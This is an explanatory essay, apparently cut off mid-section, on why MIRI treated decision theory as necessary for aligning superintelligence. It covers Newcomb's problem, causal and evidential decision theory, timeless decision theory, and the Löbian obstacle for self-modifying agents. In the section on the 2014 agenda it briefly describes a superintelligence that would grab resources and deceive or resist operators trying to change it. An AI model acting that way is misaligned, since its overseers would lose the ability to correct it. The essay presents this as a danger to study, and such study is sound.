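# Why MIRI treated decision theory as necessary for aligning superintelligence

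## What decision theory is, and what MIRI claimed about it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of building machines more intelligent than people. By its own account, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its first aim was to speed up the creation of such machines. Between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky came to see that getting them to act on human values was a separate problem, and the institute shifted most of its research to it. The institute took its present name in January 2013, shortly after handing its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University. The two organisations had agreed on the name change so that people would stop confusing them, and MIRI was also giving up its other activities to focus on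 research (MIRI, 2013). From 2013 to 2018 that research was mostly mathematics, including decision theory.

The problem is now usually called alignment, a word that came into use more than a decade after the institute took the problem up. The institute's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), calls a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. A system can fail to do this because its goals are bad, or because it has good goals and chooses badly in pursuing them. Decision theory concerns how it chooses. The agenda focuses mainly on superintelligence, which it defines in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's words as "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, both MIRI researchers, worried that if such a system chose badly when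 it mattered, nobody could correct it afterwards.

### Expected utility and the word "if"

Decision theory is the study of what makes one available action better than another, given an environment and a set of preferences. Nearly everyone in the field starts from expected utility. A utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that it comes about if the agent takes the action:

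EU(a) = P(o₁ if a) × U(o₁) + P(o₂ if a) × U(o₂) + …

The agent should take the action with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, so she had better not study. She ignores the fact that studying raises her chance of passing. If passing is worth 100 to her, the effort of studying is worth −10, and studying raises her chance of passing from 40% to 80%, then studying is worth 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) = 70, and not studying is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40.

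Her argument has a respectable form that decision theorists call dominance, in which one option is the right choice because it beats another in every possible state of the world. It fails here because whether she passes depends on what she does. Everybody agrees about the student, but people disagree about what sort of dependence counts.

An agent takes only one of the actions open to it. To evaluate the others, it must reason about counterfactuals, the situations that would have held if it had acted differently. In *Functional Decision Theory*, a later MIRI paper, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) treat the rival decision theories as agreeing on the formula above and disagreeing only about how to calculate the probability of each outcome if the agent took a given action, which amounts to a disagreement about how to construct counterfactuals.

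Evidential decision theory (EDT), which goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, uses ordinary conditional probability. For each action, the agent estimates how likely each outcome is given that it takes that action, then chooses the action with the highest expected utility. In effect, it picks the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent evaluates an action only by what it causes. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker sketched the idea in a 1972 letter, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a developed version in 1978. The computer scientist Judea Pearl later supplied a mechanical version. In it, one draws a graph with arrows from causes to effects, cuts every arrow leading into the agent's action, sets the action to the option being considered, and recomputes everything downstream of it, leaving the rest unchanged.

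The two methods usually give the same answer, because most of the evidence that an action supplies about the future comes from what the action causes. But one event can be evidence for another without causing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, the next toss is more likely to land heads too, though the first toss has no effect on it. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example that involves a choice. A sensible woman may pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If she picked up the $1, she probably had a good reason, such as a strange man nearby who was buying $1 bills for $1,000. So, conditional on her taking the $1, she probably did well. Yet if she were simply to take the $1 instead of the $100, she would be $99 poorer. Causal decision theorists conclude that conditional probabilities are the wrong tool for choosing actions.

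Both recipes are awkward to apply when the agent is a computer program. A deterministic program in a deterministic world takes exactly one action, so an agent with a sufficiently accurate picture of the world assigns probability zero to every other action. For those actions, the conditional probability P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a) is undefined, and EDT cannot evaluate the options the agent needs to compare. Pearl's recipe avoids the division by zero, but it needs a single point on the graph that stands for the agent's action, and a real machine is made of many transistors with no such point marked on them. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), the companion paper to the agenda, raises both difficulties and concludes that a satisfactory theory of counterfactuals did not yet exist.

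### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case in which EDT and CDT disagree is a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B, or both boxes. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already guessed what the agent will choose. She put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Then she went away. The agent knows all this.

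| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose each dollar is worth one unit of utility. An agent who follows EDT treats its own choice as evidence about the prediction. If it takes one box, the predictor has probably foreseen that, and the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. If it takes both, she has probably foreseen that too, and the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore takes one box.

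An agent that follows CDT reasons that the million is already either in box B or not, and that its choice can't change this. The probability p that the box is full is therefore the same whichever choice it makes. Taking only box B is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so the agent takes both. This is the student's dominance argument again, but a causal decision theorist thinks it is valid here because the choice doesn't affect what is in the box, whereas studying does affect the exam.

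The two theories recommend different choices even if the predictor is barely better than a coin toss, as long as the prize in box B is much bigger than the one in box A. If she is right with probability q, the expected payoff under EDT is $1,000,000 × q for taking one box and $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × q for taking both. These are equal when q is 50.05%, and EDT recommends taking one box whenever q is higher.

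People who favour taking one box point out that agents who do so mostly leave with a million, while agents who take both mostly leave with a thousand. The standard reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that Newcomb's problem is an odd case that happens to reward irrational people, and that a one-boxer who finds the million would still have done better by taking the other box as well. Causal decision theorists can concede that it is rational for someone who expects to meet the predictor to cultivate a disposition to take one box beforehand, even though the act itself is irrational. This distinction may seem minor to a person standing in front of the boxes, but it matters more to someone who writes an agent's decision procedure before the agent meets any predictor, because that person is choosing the agent's disposition in advance.

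Newcomb's problem does not show that EDT is the better theory. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with the smoking lesion, a problem from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In this problem, smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them lung cancer 99% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. An agent who follows CDT smokes, because abstaining cannot affect whether it has the lesion. An agent who follows EDT abstains if smokers are more than 0.1 percentage points likelier than abstainers to get cancer, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. It gives up the pleasure of smoking without reducing its risk of cancer. Defenders of EDT answer that an agent who already feels the craving learns nothing more about its arteries from deciding to smoke, so it may as well smoke. But this repaired version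 of EDT also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Each of the two standard theories does well where the other does badly, and philosophers had known this for decades before MIRI took an interest. People rarely meet anyone who can predict their choices with much accuracy, but other people may have a program's source code, run copies of it and test what it will do. For this reason, MIRI's researchers thought the philosophers' puzzle might matter to engineers.

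### Three claims about alignment

The thesis that decision theory matters for alignment comes in three versions, which are easy to run together:

(a) Alignment is impossible without a better decision theory than the ones we have.

(b) A better decision theory would make alignment easier.

(c) The puzzles, including Newcomb's problem, are symptoms of people's confusion about what an agent is.

Different evidence would count against each claim. The impossibility claim is the most vulnerable. It would be refuted by a single aligned superintelligence whose builders had never settled Newcomb's problem, and badly weakened by a convincing account of how a machine could safely work out the right decision theory for itself. The claim that decision theory makes alignment easier would survive both, but it supports working on decision theory only if the help is large compared with what the same people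 could achieve on something else. The symptom claim could be true even if no machine ever met a predictor. On that view, a formula that gave the right answer in every known puzzle would still be inadequate if it left everyone as confused about agents as before.

MIRI's 2014 texts contain all three in different proportions. In the abstract of the companion paper, Soares and Fallenstein call the study of decision theory "necessary" for aligning machines more intelligent than people, and *New report*, MIRI's December announcement of the paper, reprinted the sentence. That is close to the impossibility claim, though they call only the study of decision theory necessary, not a finished theory. The body of the paper makes a weaker claim, that without a formal account of what a good decision is, it is "very difficult to justify high confidence" in a practical method for making good decisions. On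 that account, a designer might build an aligned system but have no good grounds for believing it was aligned. Soares and Fallenstein also discuss what to do if nobody finds a satisfactory theory in time. One option is to have the machine work out which decision theory humans would have wanted if they had had longer to think. They reply that people would first have to trust the machine to make that judgement, and that this too would require further work on decision theory.

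In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein mostly claim that solving the problems they list "will make it easier" to build aligned systems later. But some lines are stronger. They believe that designing an aligned system has "theoretical prerequisites" beyond those for designing a misaligned one. Where mistakes can kill people, they think it crucial that certain theoretical insights come before the engineering. And if people reach superintelligence with methods they do not understand, they think it "unlikely that such systems could then be aligned". This is weaker than saying alignment would be impossible, but much stronger than saying theory would be convenient. Read alone, the abstract of one document and the introduction of the other give different accounts of what MIRI believed in 2014.

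The symptom claim is the hardest to find in 2014. The nearest thing to it is a passage late in the companion paper about a program that always outputs the word "Low". Soares and Fallenstein ask what would happen if that program "chose" High, and find that they cannot say what the question means. They also ask how complicated a procedure must be before it counts as an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it is one. These questions go beyond Newcomb's problem to what an agent is, which one has to know before one can say what its options are. This was an aside in 2014, but in 2018 MIRI made it central to its case and called the work deconfusion.

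MIRI's emphasis thus shifted among these three claims over the years, and an objection that refutes one may not apply to another. It therefore matters which claim MIRI was making in each text, from the earliest onward.

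## 2001 to 2013: minds that rewrite themselves

Before people spoke of alignment, Yudkowsky wrote about Friendly AI, which KurzweilAI's *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) described as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humanity. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to describe the design features that would produce one. According to the Alignment Forum's summary of this book-length text, *Creating Friendly AI*, he focused on the structure of the machine's goal system and left aside how to make the machine intelligent and which goals to give it.

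Most of his work in these years rests on the premise that such a machine could read and edit its own program. Unlike a person, who can't rewire her brain to make decisions differently, it could change any part of that program, including its goals and its procedure for choosing between actions.

### The Gandhi argument

Some people concluded from this premise that Friendly AI was impossible, because a powerful enough AI could delete whatever its builders had put in to make it behave. In the mid-2000s Yudkowsky replied that being able to change one's goals does not give one a reason to. He said he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently preferred that people not die. The institute later told the story about Gandhi, who does not want to kill anyone and so would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to.

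The argument works because an agent decides whether to change its goals using the goals it has at the time. Suppose an AI cares only about saving lives and expects to save 100 people if it stays as it is. If it rewrote itself to care only about money, it might save 10 people by accident. The rewritten AI would be content with that, but the current AI makes the decision, and it prefers saving 100 people to saving 10. In general, a future self that pursues the agent's present goals will achieve those goals better than one that pursues something else.

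If this is right, builders have to give the machine the right goals at the start, and it will then protect them, just as it would protect the wrong ones. They don't need to add a conscience to restrain it. The argument has two gaps. Somebody might bribe or threaten the agent into changing its goals. The agent also has to predict correctly what each edit to its program will do, which may be difficult when it is editing the part it predicts with. In 2004 Yudkowsky listed keeping a goal system intact through self-modification among the technical requirements of Friendly AI, but thought the problem relatively straightforward in theory. In 2013 he co-wrote a long paper explaining why it is not straightforward.

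### Why an AI researcher cared about Newcomb's problem

The Gandhi argument gives an agent reason to preserve its goals, but it also explains why the agent might discard its way of choosing actions. Yudkowsky, whose field was self-modifying AI, made this point in a 2008 blog post, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. He argued that an AI built to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem will rewrite itself to take one box if it considers in advance that it might meet the predictor.

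Causal decision theorists already accept that an agent does better by becoming a one-boxer before the predictor looks, because doing so causes the predictor to fill box B. People find this hard because their resolutions may not last. Yudkowsky pointed out that a program that can edit its own code can precommit easily. If the predictor never errs, an AI that follows CDT will get $1,000 if it leaves its code alone and $1,000,000 if it adds an exception for Newcomb's problem, so it adds the exception. Its goal is still to get money, but it no longer follows CDT.

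An AI that expected problems of this kind without knowing their exact form would need something more general than a list of exceptions. It would have to become the sort of agent that does well on all of them. Yudkowsky asked whether anyone could specify such an agent formally. He said he had worked out how, but that writing it up would take a small book, and he had more important books to write.

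Yudkowsky's 2008 post is mostly about rationality, with only a few paragraphs on AI. His first principle was that "Rational agents should WIN". He proposed working out what counts as reasonable from which agents end up with the most money, instead of starting with an idea of the reasonable choice and excusing it when it loses. He argued against a dialogue by the philosopher James Joyce, in which Rachel takes the extra $1,000 and Irene, who leaves it, is rich. Rachel admits that she wishes she were the type who refuses the money, but maintains that, being the type she is, she was right to take it. On Joyce's account, she envies Irene's options but does not endorse Irene's choice. Yudkowsky answered that only the choice itself separates Rachel from Irene's options, and that nobody should call herself more rational than someone whose mere choice she envies.

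None of this shows that an AI with the wrong decision theory would be dangerous. A machine that edits its code to win a million dollars from a predictor harms nobody, and the example might suggest that a capable AI would fix its decision theory without help. In an online discussion, Yudkowsky said that relying on this would repeat his 1999 mistake about morality, which was to leave a problem he could not state precisely to an AI because it was supposed to be very clever. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), he also claimed that an agent starting from CDT would turn itself into a "crippled and inelegant" version of the theory he was proposing.

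### Methods that an agent would keep

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) called a decision method reflectively inconsistent if an agent using it wishes it had a different one. His main example is an AI that looks ahead, prefers another method and rewrites itself. A person who can't rewrite herself is also reflectively inconsistent if she regrets the way she decides. MIRI's researchers later talked more often about reflective stability. A method is reflectively stable if an agent using it would choose to keep it even when able to change it.

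Yudkowsky saw that this could not be the whole test. Suppose a superintelligence that can read the agent's thoughts threatens to kill the agent's three-year-old daughter unless the agent picks a box by alphabetical order, without considering the consequences. An agent that maximises expected utility and can edit its own code should rewrite itself at once to choose alphabetically on that occasion. But this doesn't show that choosing alphabetically is rational, because a powerful enough being could reward any way of thinking.

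So instability counts against a method only on problems that are fair, and a good deal hangs on that word. Yudkowsky called a problem decision-determined if the outcome depends on what sort of choice the agent makes and on nothing else about the agent. The threat to the daughter fails this test because the superintelligence cares how the agent arrives at its choice. Newcomb's problem passes. The predictor fills box B for anybody she expects to take only that box, including somebody who does so because B comes later in the alphabet. (Nozick's original predictor left the box empty for people who decided by flipping a coin, so Yudkowsky had to amend the puzzle slightly.)

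A causal decision theorist who complains that the predictor rewards irrational people can appeal to a different standard of fairness, under which an outcome may depend only on actions the agent has already taken. Yudkowsky called problems that meet this standard action-determined. He granted that on these problems no agent does better than one that follows CDT, and that such an agent never wishes to change. The disagreement is therefore about whether an agent will face problems that are decision-determined but not action-determined, and whether it is to blame for doing badly on them.

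His best reason for thinking so is a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man is stranded in a desert, and the only driver who passes will rescue him if she expects him to pay her $100 in town. The rescue costs her $20 in food and petrol. Once in town, the man will have no selfish reason to pay, and he can't lie convincingly, so if he is the sort of person who wouldn't pay, she leaves him there. The driver doesn't care how he reasons, and she needs no supernatural powers. She expects to come out ahead if she thinks there is more than a one in five chance that he will pay.

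Yudkowsky went further and argued that if other agents' treatment of us depends on our dispositions even to a degree of 0.0001, then CDT gives slightly the wrong expected utilities. He was right, but a small error often leaves the best action unchanged, and he admitted that the error shrinks as the dependence gets weaker. He also pointed out that ordinary reputation raises no difficulty for CDT. If the driver judges people by what they did last time, paying her today causes drivers to trust the man tomorrow. CDT goes wrong only where others can see the disposition itself.

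EDT has the same trouble on a problem that Yudkowsky invented to show it. An experimenter gives each subject one of two sodas at random. The chocolate soda causes an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and earns the subject $1,000,000 later. The vanilla soda causes a desire for vanilla ice cream and earns nothing. The subject then chooses one of the two ice creams and gets $1,000 for eating vanilla. In past trials, 90% of the people who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda. After the drink, an agent that follows EDT expects $900,000 if it eats chocolate and $101,000 if it eats vanilla, so it eats chocolate. Before the drink, a binding promise to eat vanilla is no evidence about which soda the agent will get, so the promise is worth $501,000, against $500,000 for a promise to eat chocolate. The agent would therefore pay to stop its later self from following EDT.

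Timeless decision theory (TDT) was Yudkowsky's attempt at a method that would need no changes in either case. He explained the idea with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both computing 123 × 456. Someone can know how both were built and still not know the product. When she sees 56,088 on the Martian display, she immediately knows what the other shows, because both displays depend on that product, although neither device affects the other. Yudkowsky proposed that an agent treat its own decision the same way, choosing as though it controlled the output of the computation it is running, wherever that computation runs. If the predictor works by running the same computation, the agent's choice also determines her prediction, so the agent takes one box. Which soda it drank does not depend on its computation, so it eats vanilla.

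He claimed that this behaviour was reflectively consistent on decision-determined problems. A commenter on the 2009 post soon produced an apparent counterexample. It uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. You submit a program to play against programs that use TDT. They know what you have submitted, but each thinks it equally likely that it is playing your program or another one like itself. Suppose you submit a program that uses CDT, which always defects. Each TDT program calculates that if it cooperates, it gets 5 half the time and 0 half the time, or 2.5 on average. If it defects, the others like it will defect as well, and it gets 1. So it cooperates, and your program gets 6. If you had submitted a TDT program, every program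 would have cooperated and you would have got 5. An agent that uses TDT would therefore choose to submit a program that does not use TDT.

Yudkowsky replied that his claim did not cover the example, because the other programs respond to how your program decides as well as to what it decides. That is a fair answer, but it means that a decision theory is reflectively stable only relative to a list of problems, and the list matters a great deal if the world contains programs that read each other's code. He had already said that he could not solve several problems of this kind. The cryptographer Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) partly in response to such gaps. Yudkowsky also conceded in the 2010 paper that he had never seen a formal way to compare the expected utility of decision methods, so he could demonstrate instability only one problem at a time.

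### From a private list to a research programme

Yudkowsky said the next item on his list of theoretical work was a reflective decision theory, one that could describe an agent modifying the part of itself that does the modifying. He told an interviewer that after writing a book on rationality and taking a year to study mathematics, he planned to devote himself to the decision theory of self-modifying systems from then on.

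Others at the institute took up decision theory partly because the work could be delegated. In 2009, a participant in its summer project asked Eliezer Yudkowsky whether any Friendly AI problem could be split off for someone else to write up. He said that the answer was almost always no, and that the only exception he could think of was the unsolved cases in timeless decision theory. Ease of delegation is a sensible reason for a small organisation to work on a problem, but it doesn't show how much a solution would help.

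The justification also became looser as it spread. A biography on the website of Edge, an online science magazine, gives one example of what Friendly AI requires: a reflective decision theory, as a foundation for agents that keep stable preferences while rewriting their source code. *Reflective Decision Theory*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the discussion site where Yudkowsky published much of this work, begins with an AI that rewrites itself to win at Newcomb's problem. It concludes that reflective consistency would be needed to make sure the AI preserved friendly values as it modified itself. That conclusion doesn't follow from the Newcomb example. The AI that learns to take one box has changed its decision method but kept its values, and by the Gandhi argument it has a reason to keep them.

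At the start of 2013, the institute shifted from strategy research to technical research. In an October 2013 conversation recorded by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2013), a MIRI participant said that his reasons for the change differed somewhat from Yudkowsky's. He thought the institute needed to start on technical work. He also expected the quickest route to general AI to be a "massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which would look very different from anything designed for safety from the beginning. MIRI's researchers thus began their mathematical work knowing that the first powerful systems might not resemble the agents in their theorems.

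### Agents that approve copies of themselves

The institute published that programme's results in a series called Open Problems in Friendly AI. The second paper was *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), by Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff, who had refined it at workshops in November 2012 and April 2013 with Paul Christiano, Mihaly Barasz and others. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked what sort of agent would approve building another agent much like itself, with the same goals, which would then approve another, and so on. They called this tiling, after the repeating pattern. An agent that rewrites its own code is a special case, since it is building its own replacement.

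They studied agents that act on proofs. An AI that improves itself might make a million changes to its code, and a single bad one could be fatal. If each change had a one in a million chance of ruining it, the overall chance of ruin would be about 63%. At one in a billion, it would be about 0.1%. Testing and informal judgement rarely give that much confidence, but a mathematical proof might.

Let T be a formal proof system that can do ordinary arithmetic, and let G be the statement that the agent's goal is met. The agent takes an action only if it has found a proof in T that the action leads to G. Suppose it considers building a successor that obeys the same rule. The successor will face situations that the parent can't foresee, and may well be cleverer, so the parent can't check its actions one by one. Instead, the parent has to reason in general terms that the successor will take only actions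 that T proves lead to G, and that what T proves is true, so whatever the successor does will lead to G.

The parent cannot prove the middle step of that argument, that what T proves is true. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □φ for "T proves φ", where φ is any statement. Löb's theorem is:

If T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

In words, the system can prove "if I can prove this statement, then it is true" only about statements that it can prove anyway. This is strange at first sight, since people readily say that whatever they could prove would be true. The proof depends on a self-referential sentence, ψ, which is equivalent in T to "if T proves ψ, then φ". Methods due to Kurt Gödel guarantee that one exists. Suppose that T does prove (□φ → φ). Then:

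1. If T proves ψ, it can unpack ψ to get "if T proves ψ, then φ". It can also check its own proof of ψ, and so it proves φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves (□ψ → □φ).
2. Putting this together with (□φ → φ), T proves (□ψ → φ).
3. But (□ψ → φ) is what ψ amounts to, so T proves ψ.
4. T can verify that it has proved ψ, so it proves □ψ, and from line 2 it then proves φ.

Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency follows from Löb's theorem when φ is "0 = 1". A system that proves "if this system proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" has in effect proved its own consistency, and by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1.

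Let b stand for "the successor does this particular action". The parent's attempt to approve the successor now goes as follows:

1. From the successor's code, the parent proves that the successor will do b only if T proves that b leads to G. In symbols, b → □(b → G).
2. What the parent needs is b → G.
3. To get there, it needs □(b → G) → (b → G), which says that T is right about this action.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves that statement only if it already proves b → G.

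So the parent can approve the successor only by doing the successor's work in advance and proving each of its possible actions safe. MIRI's researchers called this the Löbian obstacle. It prevents an agent from approving even an exact copy of itself. The agent's self tomorrow is such a copy, so the agent can't give a general reason to trust that either. This is a much worse problem than the familiar one that some true statements have no proof, which would only make the agent pass up some safe actions.

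One repair is to give the parent a stronger proof system than its successor's. Call the successor's system T₀, and let T₁ be T₀ plus, for every statement φ, the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ". A parent that uses T₁ has the missing step for T₀, so it can approve a successor that uses T₀. But that successor can't approve another agent using T₀, for the reason above. A hundred generations would require starting with T₁₀₀, and each agent would have a weaker system than its parent, until the last couldn't build a successor. Adding the axioms of self-trust to a single system doesn't work either. If a system proves (□φ → φ) for every φ, then by Löb's theorem it proves every φ, including false ones.

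The tiling work aimed to find agents that could rewrite their own code without being forced into changes such as believing less mathematics each time. Part of the difficulty comes from requiring proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. But he had not shown that such agents would approve their successors, and twelve years later *Understanding Trust* was still only sketching basic results of that kind.

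The 2013 LessWrong discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* defends the project modestly and does not claim that the work is necessary. It grants that it is "neither obvious nor certain" that working on Löb's theorem brings anyone closer to Friendly AI, and that the problem might be a shallow one that the eventual builders of an AI will solve in passing. It defends the work on the grounds that clearly stated difficulties are rare, and that people learn more about self-modification by finding out whether a proof goes through than by verbal argument.

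### Wanting to change and being unable to approve

The work on Newcomb's problem and the work on tiling both concern agents that modify themselves, so people easily take support for one as support for the other. An AI that follows CDT and expects to meet a predictor can evaluate its alternatives well enough, and it prefers a different decision method. The agent in the tiling paper is willing to have its successor use the same method but can't prove that doing so is safe.

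Each problem can occur without the other, so solving the tiling problem would not settle how many boxes to take in Newcomb's problem. An agent that relies on probabilities and never proves anything about its successors may still want to stop following CDT before it meets Newcomb's predictor. An agent in a world where nobody predicts anything and CDT always gives the best answer would still run into Löb's theorem if it insisted on proof before building a copy of itself.

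Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda puts decision theory and Vingean reflection under separate headings. Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is the question of how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. Demski and colleagues later connected the two topics by asking which versions of UDT tile.

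## 2014: the research agenda's case for theory before engineering

The work on self-modifying agents had left MIRI with several hard mathematical problems but no general argument for solving such problems before building anything. Soares and Fallenstein gave one in the research agenda MIRI released at the end of 2014.

The agenda begins with what a superintelligent machine would do by default. Such a machine would not share our evolutionary history, so there is no reason to expect it to crave power as some people do or to have a human sense of fairness. But more resources help with nearly any goal, and people are already using the resources there are, so a machine with almost any goal would have reason to take them. It would also have reason to deceive or resist operators who tried to change it.

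To avoid this, builders have to make an agent that reliably pursues the goals they give it, find a way to specify good goals, and keep the agent cooperative while they correct their own mistakes. The agenda sorts six research topics under these three challenges.

| Challenge | Topic | What researchers need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Highly reliable agent designs | Realistic world-models | How an agent can learn about, and pursue goals in, a world that contains it |
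| | Decision theory | What makes one available action the best |
| | Logical uncertainty | How to reason about facts that follow from what one knows, but that one hasn't worked out |
| | Vingean reflection | How an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself |
| Error-tolerant agent designs | Corrigibility | How to build an agent that doesn't resist correction |
| Value specification | Value learning | How an agent can learn what its operators want, and come to pursue it |

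Decision theory is one of six topics in the agenda, which does not rank it above the others. The agenda gives the most space to reliable agents because that challenge raised the most questions that people could work on at the time. Soares and Fallenstein also warn that a reliable agent with the wrong goals would do harm. Someone who tells a machine to cure cancer wants it to do so without doing anything terrible, but the machine might kidnap people to experiment on, and a perfect decision theory would only make it better at this.

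### The argument in steps

The general case for theory runs roughly as follows.

1. A superintelligent system will act in situations that its builders never imagined, and its mistakes could be catastrophic.
2. Good behaviour in tests does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, even if the tests are extensive.
3. To be justifiably confident in the system, its builders must therefore understand why it will behave well.
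4. For that they need a precise statement of the problem they want it to solve, and an explanation of why this particular system will solve it.
5. The explanation has to wait until somebody has a design, but people can work on the statement of the problem now.
6. A system that acts in the world has to pick the best action available to it, and nobody can yet say precisely what "best available" means.

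So people should find out what it means before they build the system.

The evidence that testing isn't enough comes from an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell published in 2002. They used a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies candidate designs and keeps those that score best. Its task was to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls regularly. Engineers build oscillators with capacitors, but one of the evolved circuits used none. It had turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio receiver and was amplifying a signal from a nearby computer.

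That circuit passed its test, but it would have failed in a room without a computer. Soares made a further point in a fuller version of the argument that MIRI published in July 2015. If the experimenters had tested their algorithm on a simulated board with every feature they considered relevant, they would not have thought to include radio reception, and no amount of testing would have revealed the danger. A more intelligent search would find more such tricks, and its builders would be even less likely to anticipate them.

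This example is good evidence that tests can mislead, and it supports the demand for a precise statement of the problem. The claim that such a statement must include a theory of good decisions needs separate support. Bird and Layzell could have ruled out the radio by writing down that they wanted an oscillator that works with no other computers around. That is a more careful statement of the goal, so it belongs with value specification.

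### Chess, Poe and Shannon

The agenda uses chess as its main illustration of what a precise statement can do. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a machine that supposedly played chess. Poe knew of Charles Babbage's calculating machine, and he argued that the Turk could not work the same way. Each step in algebra follows necessarily from the last, he reasoned, so gears can carry it out. But no move in chess follows necessarily from the position on the board, and even if one player's moves did, the opponent's would not. Poe was right to conclude that the Turk was a hoax, but wrong to conclude that only a mind could play chess.

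In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a machine could, in principle, play chess perfectly. It would list every possible sequence of legal moves to the end of the game, then work backwards. Suppose White has two moves. The first lets Black choose between a position that wins for White and one that wins for Black, while the second leads to a draw whatever Black replies. Black will choose to win if he can, so the first move counts as a loss for White, and she should play the second. Repeating this from the final positions back to the opening gives the best move at every point. Poe was wrong because the opponent's reply doesn't have to be determined in advance if the machine can consider every reply.

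No computer can search the whole tree of chess games, so practical programs look some way ahead and then estimate who is winning. Because of Shannon's description, programmers know that this estimate approximates the result of a complete search. Soares and Fallenstein think it would be "quite difficult to justify confidence" in a chess program's shortcuts without the idea of a complete search. They want a similar description for intelligent agents in general.

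Deep Blue, the program that beat the human world chess champion, was far more complicated than Shannon's ideal player. *Unbounded analysis*, a wiki article on this way of working, argues that showing Poe Deep Blue's code while hiding Shannon's outline would not have helped him. If people can't say how they would solve a problem with unlimited computing power, they are confused about what the problem is.

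In the 2015 post, Soares turned this into a method for finding research problems, by asking what people would still be unable to do if the task were much easier. He imagined a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to factories and laboratories, with the simple goal of making as much diamond as possible. The computer would have to model the world, predict the outcome of each possible plan, and pick the plan predicted to produce the most diamond. Soares claimed that nobody knew how to program any of these steps, even with that much computing power.

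Decision theory comes in at the prediction step, because the computer has to predict what would happen under plans it won't carry out. Soares spent nearly all his explanation on the modelling step, including how a program could keep track of diamond after learning that atoms have parts, and left the difficulties of the other two steps to the agenda.

The chess analogy gives weaker support for decision theory than it seems to. The rules of chess determine what would happen after every legal move, including the moves a player rejects, and the player is not a piece on the board. Shannon could therefore take for granted what would happen if a player chose a different move. MIRI was concerned with agents that are part of the world they reason about, and these agents have no such rules to rely on. The analogy shows how useful an ideal solution can be once people have it, but not that one exists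 for agents of this kind.

Chess programmers also learn whether their shortcuts work by playing thousands of games, and losing some of them does little harm. The case for having the theory first therefore rests much more on the claim that a failure with a superintelligence would be irreversible than on anything about chess. Someone who expects to make mistakes with weaker systems and learn from them will find the argument less pressing.

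Soares and Fallenstein concede that application has often come before theory, though they don't want that to happen here. Soares similarly conceded in 2015 that researchers could probably have gone quite far with neural networks without understanding probability theory, though they would have found it harder to design highly reliable algorithms. That supports the claim that theory makes alignment easier, but doesn't show that alignment is impossible without it. He also listed people who had laid foundations before anybody could use them, such as Alan Turing and Alonzo Church for computation and Andrey Kolmogorov for probability. These examples show that the approach can work, but Soares did not count the attempts that led nowhere.

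### Decision theory against the agenda's own criteria

Many theoretical questions could be called prerequisites for safe AI. To choose among them, Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a problem is tractable, uncrowded, focused on alignment, and unsafe to delegate to machines. Decision theory meets some of these criteria better than others.

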